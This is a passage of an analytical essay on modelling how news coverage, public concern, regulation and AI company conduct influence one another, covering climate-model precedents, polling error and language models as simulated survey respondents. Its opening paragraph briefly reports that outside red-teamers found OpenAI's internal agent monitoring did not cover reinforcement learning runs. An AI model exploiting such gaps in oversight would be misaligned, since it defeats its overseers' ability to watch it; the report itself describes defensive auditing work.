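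There is little evidence of change in AI development itself. The best example is OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, which did not cover reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, when METR and Redwood Research began testing it. METR reported this in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. However, outside experts found the gap, and there is no sign that public opinion contributed to the change.

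Development otherwise continued. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases don't prove that the warnings had no effect, since the companies might have moved even faster without them. Amodei also says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. METR's estimate can't show whether the warnings had an effect, because it mostly covers the months before September. If METR repeated the estimate in spring 2027 using the same method, the result could show whether Anthropic had slowed down.

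The companies also kept lobbying. OpenAI's reported spending on lobbying the US government rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has upped its lobbying efforts nearly sevenfold* (2025). Industry donors later financed election campaigns against strict rules. But lobbying totals don't show whether a company supported or opposed regulation. Amodei's proposal for a law is also lobbying, and it favours rules that would bind his own company.

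This order fits the inequality *c* < *pH*. A statement requires little of a company, disclosure requires more, and slowing down could make it lose its lead. A model with a single variable for company conduct would average large changes in statements with almost none in development. A better model would have separate equations for statements, disclosure and development, with public concern having the weakest effect on development.

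### Companies as a source of coverage

AI companies also help create the coverage that puts pressure on them. In January 2026, Amodei gave Axios an advance copy of a 38-page warning about AI. In September he told CBS News that the pace of AI's growth was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). He was also in the news that month as the target of Trump's supporters, but he had not sought that coverage.

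This makes cause and effect hard to separate. Suppose a company publishes a warning and a new safety programme on the same day, and the warning produces 500 news stories. A researcher who saw heavy coverage coincide with better conduct might conclude that the press had forced the company to act, when the company had caused both. Researchers should therefore count stories that began with a company's own announcement separately from those that began with an accident, a leak or a critic.

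### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Critics argue that a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Critics also argue that warnings help leading companies obtain rules their rivals can't meet. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

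Amodei replies that Anthropic has informed the public about risks and supported regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that he was working on AI's dangers by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, also rejects the charge and thinks Amodei feels obliged to describe what is coming, but a reader's impression of his character can't settle the matter. Amodei's work from 2016 is better evidence that his worry came before the company, though a sincere belief can later become useful in business.

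People who risk losing something by giving a warning are harder to dismiss. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but weak evidence about the motives of executives whose shares gain value as the company grows.

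The charge combines two claims that need different tests. The first is that warnings help sales. Researchers could show business customers the same product with or without its maker's warning about catastrophe, and ask what they would pay. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could also check whether the price rises more after its executives issue warnings than after outsiders issue similar ones. They would need many warnings to compare, because other news moves the price every day.

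The other claim is that companies issue warnings *in order to* help sales. Internal documents would be the best evidence, and the November lawsuit might reveal some if it gets far enough. The claim would look weak if executives had expressed the same fears in private years before a share offering, and stronger if marketing staff had chosen the wording or if warnings clustered before funding rounds.

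The rules a company supports are also evidence of its motives. A limit that slows every developer equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, so Anthropic could support it out of sincere concern or self-interest. If Anthropic also supported a limit that applied only to the most advanced developer and let the others catch up, self-interest would be a much weaker explanation.

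## Can such a model be fitted to data and used to forecast?

The best precedent for fitting such a model comes from climate research. In 2022 the economist Frances Moore and five colleagues published a model in *Nature* that connects public opinion, climate policy, technology and warming. In most climate models, the researcher sets how ambitious policy is, and the model calculates the resulting temperature. In Moore's model, policy responds to public opinion, and opinion responds to policy and the weather.

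### How the climate model works

Moore (2022), in *How to model society’s response to climate change*, describes six parts:

- Opinion, meaning how many people support climate policy.
- Adoption, the share of people who change their own behaviour.
- Cognition, what people conclude about the climate from the weather they experience.
- Policy, such as a carbon tax.
- Emissions, compared with a future without climate policy.
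- Climate, the global temperature that results from those emissions.

Eight feedbacks connect these parts. Researchers have measured some of them well, such as the fall in the cost of clean technologies as people install more of them. The evidence for others comes mainly from case studies. For example, people may take a new law as a sign of what is acceptable and so become more likely to support the next one, the opposite of Wlezien's thermostat. In an interview with Resources, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, Moore said that people's idea of normal weather shifts within about five years, so slow warming can go unnoticed.

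The model's six parts do not include news coverage, which limits its use as a template for AI. dana1981 (2022), in *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success*, quotes the climate scientist Drew Shindell, who suggested that frequent reports of battery fires in electric cars could turn opinion into a balancing feedback. *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* presents another climate model, in which media coverage does speed up social learning, though each further increase in coverage has less effect.

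Moore's team had no direct measurements for many of the feedbacks, so it used historical data to narrow the range of possible parameter values. As Moore explains in Roberts's interview, *Fran Moore on how to represent social change in climate models*, the team started part of the model in about 2010 and ran it forward with a very large number of parameter combinations. It compared each run with answers to a Pew question repeated in about nine rich countries and with the average carbon price from taxes and trading schemes, and treated the combinations that fit these data better as more likely. In a second exercise, the team used a study of how Swedish carbon prices affected emissions.

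A short, smooth record isn't enough to estimate every parameter precisely. In the small model of coverage and concern, the long-run effect of coverage on concern is *g*/(1 − *d*). This equals 1 if *g* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, and also if both are 0.5. If coverage rose slowly for ten years, the two versions would fit almost equally well. But after a single month of heavy coverage, concern would rise five times as much in the second version and then halve every month.

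Given this uncertainty, the team ran the model 100,000 times, each time with different parameters, and sorted the results into five groups. Moore gives the share for the largest group, and dana1981 gives approximate figures for the others.

| Group | Share of runs | What happens | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | Policy tightens over two decades | 2.3°C |
| Aggressive action | More than a quarter | Governments do more | Below 2°C |
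| Technical challenges | Almost a fifth | Similar policy, but clean technology stays expensive | About 3°C |
| Delayed recognition, and little and late | About 5% together | Governments do less | 3–3.5°C |

The results depended most on how opinion spreads, how quickly politicians respond to it, how fast technology improves and how much people misread the weather. Small changes in some of these could "trigger a cascade of feedbacks", Moore said in UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*.

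However, such cascades are possible partly because of how the model was designed. Moore told Roberts that the team had "built a model to be tippy" because it was looking for tipping points, and that it would pay more attention to balancing feedback in a larger version. *Tipping to Climate Action (2025)* uses a simpler model, with parameters set so that opinion tips in about half of the runs. That share is therefore an assumption, and the paper calls its results qualitative.

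Emissions on the modal path closely matched countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement, which the team had not used. This is encouraging, but matching pledges is weaker evidence than matching later events.

### What AI lacks

Climate modellers can calculate warming from emissions using well-tested physics, but no equivalent measure exists for how dangerous AI has become. A modeller therefore can't easily tell whether public concern rose because the danger grew or because news coverage changed.

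AI rules also have no common unit like a carbon price. Moore conceded that a carbon price misses other climate policies, such as fuel economy standards, and hoped only that it captured the rate of change. AI also has no counterpart to the Swedish study, because no one has measured how much a rule in force reduced the risk.

An advantage of forecasting public concern about AI is that a forecast for next month can be tested within weeks, whereas the forecast of 2.3°C of warming can't be tested until 2100.

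### Too few polls, and too much noise

Polls on AI seldom form a consistent time series. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) presents a survey weighted to represent registered voters. By March 2026 Epoch AI had changed pollsters and was surveying all adults (Epoch AI, 2026), and by October it had changed the wording of several questions. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on questions about AI use from April, August and November 2025, but NORC asked about AI's effect on society in only two of those months.

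A modeller can write each result as

poll result = true concern + offset + sampling error

The offset is the lasting effect of a pollster's methods and wording. A pollster that changes a question can estimate it by giving the old version to a random half of the sample and the new one to the other half. With 1,000 people in each half, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the pollster would need to keep using both versions for several months.

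Sampling error is a problem even when the wording stays the same. A poll of 1,000 people, such as Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026), has a margin of error of about 3.1 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points because both have sampling error, so polls taken a month apart could not reliably detect a four-point rise in concern.

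The margin of error widens further when pollsters weight the sample, counting some people more than others to make it resemble the country. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for 1,330 adults, so they are about as informative as 790 people chosen purely at random. With the same design effect, the margin for the difference between two polls of 1,000 would be 5.7 points.

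Suppose an accident raises concern by 10 points. After a month, 9 points of that rise remain if monthly persistence is 0.9, and 8 remain if it is 0.8. To measure a difference between two polls to within one point, a pollster would need about 19,000 people in each. The two cases are easier to tell apart after six months, when 5.3 points would remain in the first and 2.6 in the second, but other events may also have changed opinion by then.

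A cheaper remedy is to interview the same people again. If people's answers in one month have a correlation of 0.8 with their answers in another, the margin of error for the change falls from 4.4 points to about 2. But being asked about AI every month may make people follow the subject more closely, so the pollster should also interview some new people each time.

None of these margins covers fake answers. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI bots could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only $22 from Pew's panel, whose members Pew selects at random. Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably. If the number of bots grows, an open survey could show a trend in opinion that does not exist.

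### Separating coverage from concern

If coverage raises concern and concern raises coverage, the correlation between them doesn't measure either effect. The usual first step is vector autoregression, which predicts each quantity from earlier values of all of them. The two equations for coverage and concern are a simple example. A researcher estimates *g* by measuring how much higher concern is after a month of heavy coverage than expected from its previous level.

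The order of events helps because September's concern can't cause August's coverage, but it doesn't prove that the coverage caused the concern. A company might announce a product launch in August, which makes news immediately and worries people in September when they try the product. Monthly data also can't show the order of effects that take only days, so a researcher has to assume which quantity moved first within the month. Weekly data would reduce this problem but require far more polling.

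Such models also need a lot of data. A version with coverage, concern, policy and company conduct, using two months of history for each, has nine numbers to estimate in each equation and 36 in total. There are only 48 months from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, through November 2026, and Pew asked its main question about once a year. Sampling error also makes a series look less persistent than it is. If it accounts for half of the variation in a monthly series, a true persistence of 0.9 will look like about 0.45.

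A better estimate uses something that changes coverage for reasons unrelated to AI. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg took this approach to natural disasters in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), using the Olympic Games. Disasters got less news coverage during the Games, and the US government was less likely to send aid.

Suppose newspapers print 40 fewer stories on AI risk in weeks dominated by a big unrelated event, and concern is 0.8 points lower afterwards. The estimated effect is then 0.02 points per story. This estimate applies only to the stories editors drop in a busy week, which are probably the least dramatic. The method works better for concern than for salience, because an event such as a war can push AI down voters' lists of priorities whatever the papers print about AI.

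Survey experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can therefore give a range for *g*, although a modeller has to guess how reading five headlines in one sitting compares with a month of ordinary news. It makes sense to estimate the effect of coverage on concern from experiments, and persistence from time series.

### When a working policy looks useless

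In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days and the rooms stay at 20°C. Someone who compared only gas use and room temperature would find no relationship, and might conclude that the boiler does not heat the house.

Balancing feedback can hide the effect of AI rules in the same way. Suppose alarming news adds 10, 20 and then 30 points to concern over three years, and legislators respond with rules that remove the same amount. Concern stays flat while the rules get stricter, so the rules appear to have no effect. If the rules remove only half as much, concern rises by 5, 10 and 15 points as they get stricter. A simple comparison would then suggest that the rules increase concern, even though each one reduced it.

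The remedy is to find policy changes that public concern did not cause. For example, a court might strike down a state's AI law on technical grounds, or a law might take effect on a date that legislators fixed long before. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so pollsters could compare New Yorkers with people in similar states before and after that date. Some New Yorkers may have already reacted when the governor signed it, though.

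A cheaper test would be to survey Californians, tell a random half of them what SB 53 requires, and then ask all of them how worried they are about AI. The difference in worry between the two halves would estimate *h*, the reassurance from rules, among people who know about them. The effect on the whole public would be smaller if few people hear of the law.

### Rare events and a changing system

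Large shocks provide the most information about the parameters, but they are few. Suppose a modeller counts two major episodes of alarm in four years. If such episodes occur at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 16 years to nearly two a year, and better polling would not narrow that range.

Shocks involving other technologies, such as Three Mile Island and Love Canal, can suggest how long alarm lasts, if the modeller allows for large differences from AI. The data should also include smaller events, such as resignations that attracted little notice, because a model fitted only to famous cases will overestimate the usual reaction.

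The parameters may also change as more people use AI and the parties take sides. A modeller can let parameters drift over time or fit only recent data, but both leave fewer observations for each estimate. Moore described the opposite danger to Roberts, that a model made to match the past exactly may rule out future changes.

### What a small error costs

As Roe warned, small errors in the estimated loop gain matter most when feedback is strong. If the gain is between 0.7 and 0.9, the multiplier for a lasting change is between 3.3 and 10.

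The loop gain would be hard to estimate even to within 0.1, because it is sensitive to the persistence of concern. Suppose the gain is 0.8 when persistence is 0.9. If persistence is really 0.88, the gain is 0.67, and if it is 0.92, the gain is 1, at which point the linear model has no upper limit. The polls described above could not distinguish those values.

Short forecasts are much less sensitive to the loop gain. Suppose the earlier model receives one extra unit of coverage every month, with *b* adjusted to give a gain of either 0.7 or 0.9. In the sixth month, coverage is 2.26 with the lower gain and 2.34 with the higher, a difference of under 4%. It eventually settles at 6.7 with the lower gain and 20 with the higher. A model could therefore forecast well for six months with the wrong loop gain, so good short forecasts are weak evidence for its long-run predictions.

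### Can language models fill the gaps?

If polls are scarce, a researcher might ask a language model to estimate the answers instead. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested this with 16 models. They define a model's worth as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

worth = *V*/*G*

*G* is the model's average squared error, and *V* is the average squared error of a single random respondent.

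The models estimated, without web search, the results of 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after their own training had ended. The table converts the models' results into a typical error on a question that divides people evenly.

| Source of the estimate | Worth in people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 7 | 19 points |
| Best model | 49 | 7 points |
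| The same question in an earlier poll | 286 | 3 points |
| Best result for a model shown that earlier poll | 390 | 2.5 points |
| A random sample of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The rows on earlier polls come from a different set of 44 questions, which one American pollster repeated within five weeks. Without the earlier results, the models' predictions on those questions were as accurate as polls of 18 to 86 people.

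Adding the best model's estimate to a real poll of 1,000 people would only reduce the margin of error from 3.1 points to 3.0. Using more models barely helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On older surveys, all 16 models together were as informative as polling 25 people, compared with 23 for the best one alone. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is not a sign of accuracy.

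A Pew team compared synthetic surveys with real ones and also got discouraging results. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they exaggerated differences between groups. The errors for Republicans would be a particular problem for a model of AI opinion, because Republicans' views may have shifted most after the September warnings.

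In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulated sample came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. In December 2025, Verasight put other researchers' questions to 2,000 adults. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that simulated answers failed to match the human ones on both political and non-political subjects. Verasight sells polls of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but Pew's test points the same way.

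Language models are more useful for estimating how different groups answered a poll when the overall result is known. When Bang and colleagues gave the best model a poll's national figure and asked for the answers of groups such as women or party members, its estimates became as informative as surveying 163 people in each group, up from 27 without the figure. This could help with small groups, but it would add less to the comparison between the parties because a national poll of 1,000 usually includes more than 163 Republicans.

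### Forecasting opinion and legislation

The most important result for forecasting in Bang and colleagues' tests is that assuming no change since the earlier poll works well over a few weeks. Most models did not reliably improve on that forecast. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which adjusted the earlier figures by less than a point on average and improved on them by about a third. This suggests that a language model can sometimes predict which way opinion is moving, but 44 questions from the weeks around one election are too few to rely on.

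Tests on past events can also mislead a forecaster, because the results may be in a language model's training data. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as a sample of 345 people, compared with 13 to 79 people on the other older surveys. Memorization is a likely explanation. A fair test uses only results published after the model was trained.

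No published test seems to have scored forecasts of AI legislation across a large number of bills. Because most bills fail, a forecaster could score well on such a test without knowing anything about individual bills. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the bill passed, 0 if it failed), so lower is better. If 5 of 100 bills pass, giving every bill a 5% chance scores 0.0475, while giving every bill a 50% chance scores 0.25. A model of public opinion would have to score below 0.0475, and also below a forecast based only on how far each bill had advanced.

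### A workable procedure

A group of researchers could start now with modest resources:

1. Ask the same questions every month about worry over a named danger, the issues that matter most, and demand for government action. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly survey that began in October with 2,015 randomly recruited adults, fixed core questions and open data. It covers people's feelings about AI and their use of it, so salience would need another source.
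2. Publish an open index of coverage. It should count stories each week by the danger they describe, and separate those that began with a company's announcement. Researchers should check a fresh sample by hand every few months in case the software's errors change.
3. Keep a dated list of policies and company actions, and enter each one as it happens. If researchers chose the events after seeing the polls, they would be tempted to pick the ones that fit.
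4. Give every parameter a range. Run the model with thousands of combinations, keep those that match the record, and report only the conclusions that most of them share.
5. Publish each prediction before the next poll, and score it against a forecast of no change.

A useful model has to predict the next poll better than the average of the past year's polls does, as well as better than the last poll does, because sampling error makes the last poll too easy to beat. Even if opinion never moved, two polls of 1,000 people would differ by chance. Predicting the average instead of the last poll would then cut the squared error nearly in half, without any idea of why opinion changes.

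The first year of scores will show little about whether the model works. A model no better than the benchmark has about a 7% chance of beating it in at least 9 months out of 12, and about a 2% chance of doing so in at least 10. The researchers should also publish conditional forecasts, such as how far concern will rise if an accident doubles coverage for a month, and define "accident" in advance. Most of these forecasts will never be scored because their conditions won't be met, but the rest will test what the model adds to a no-change forecast.
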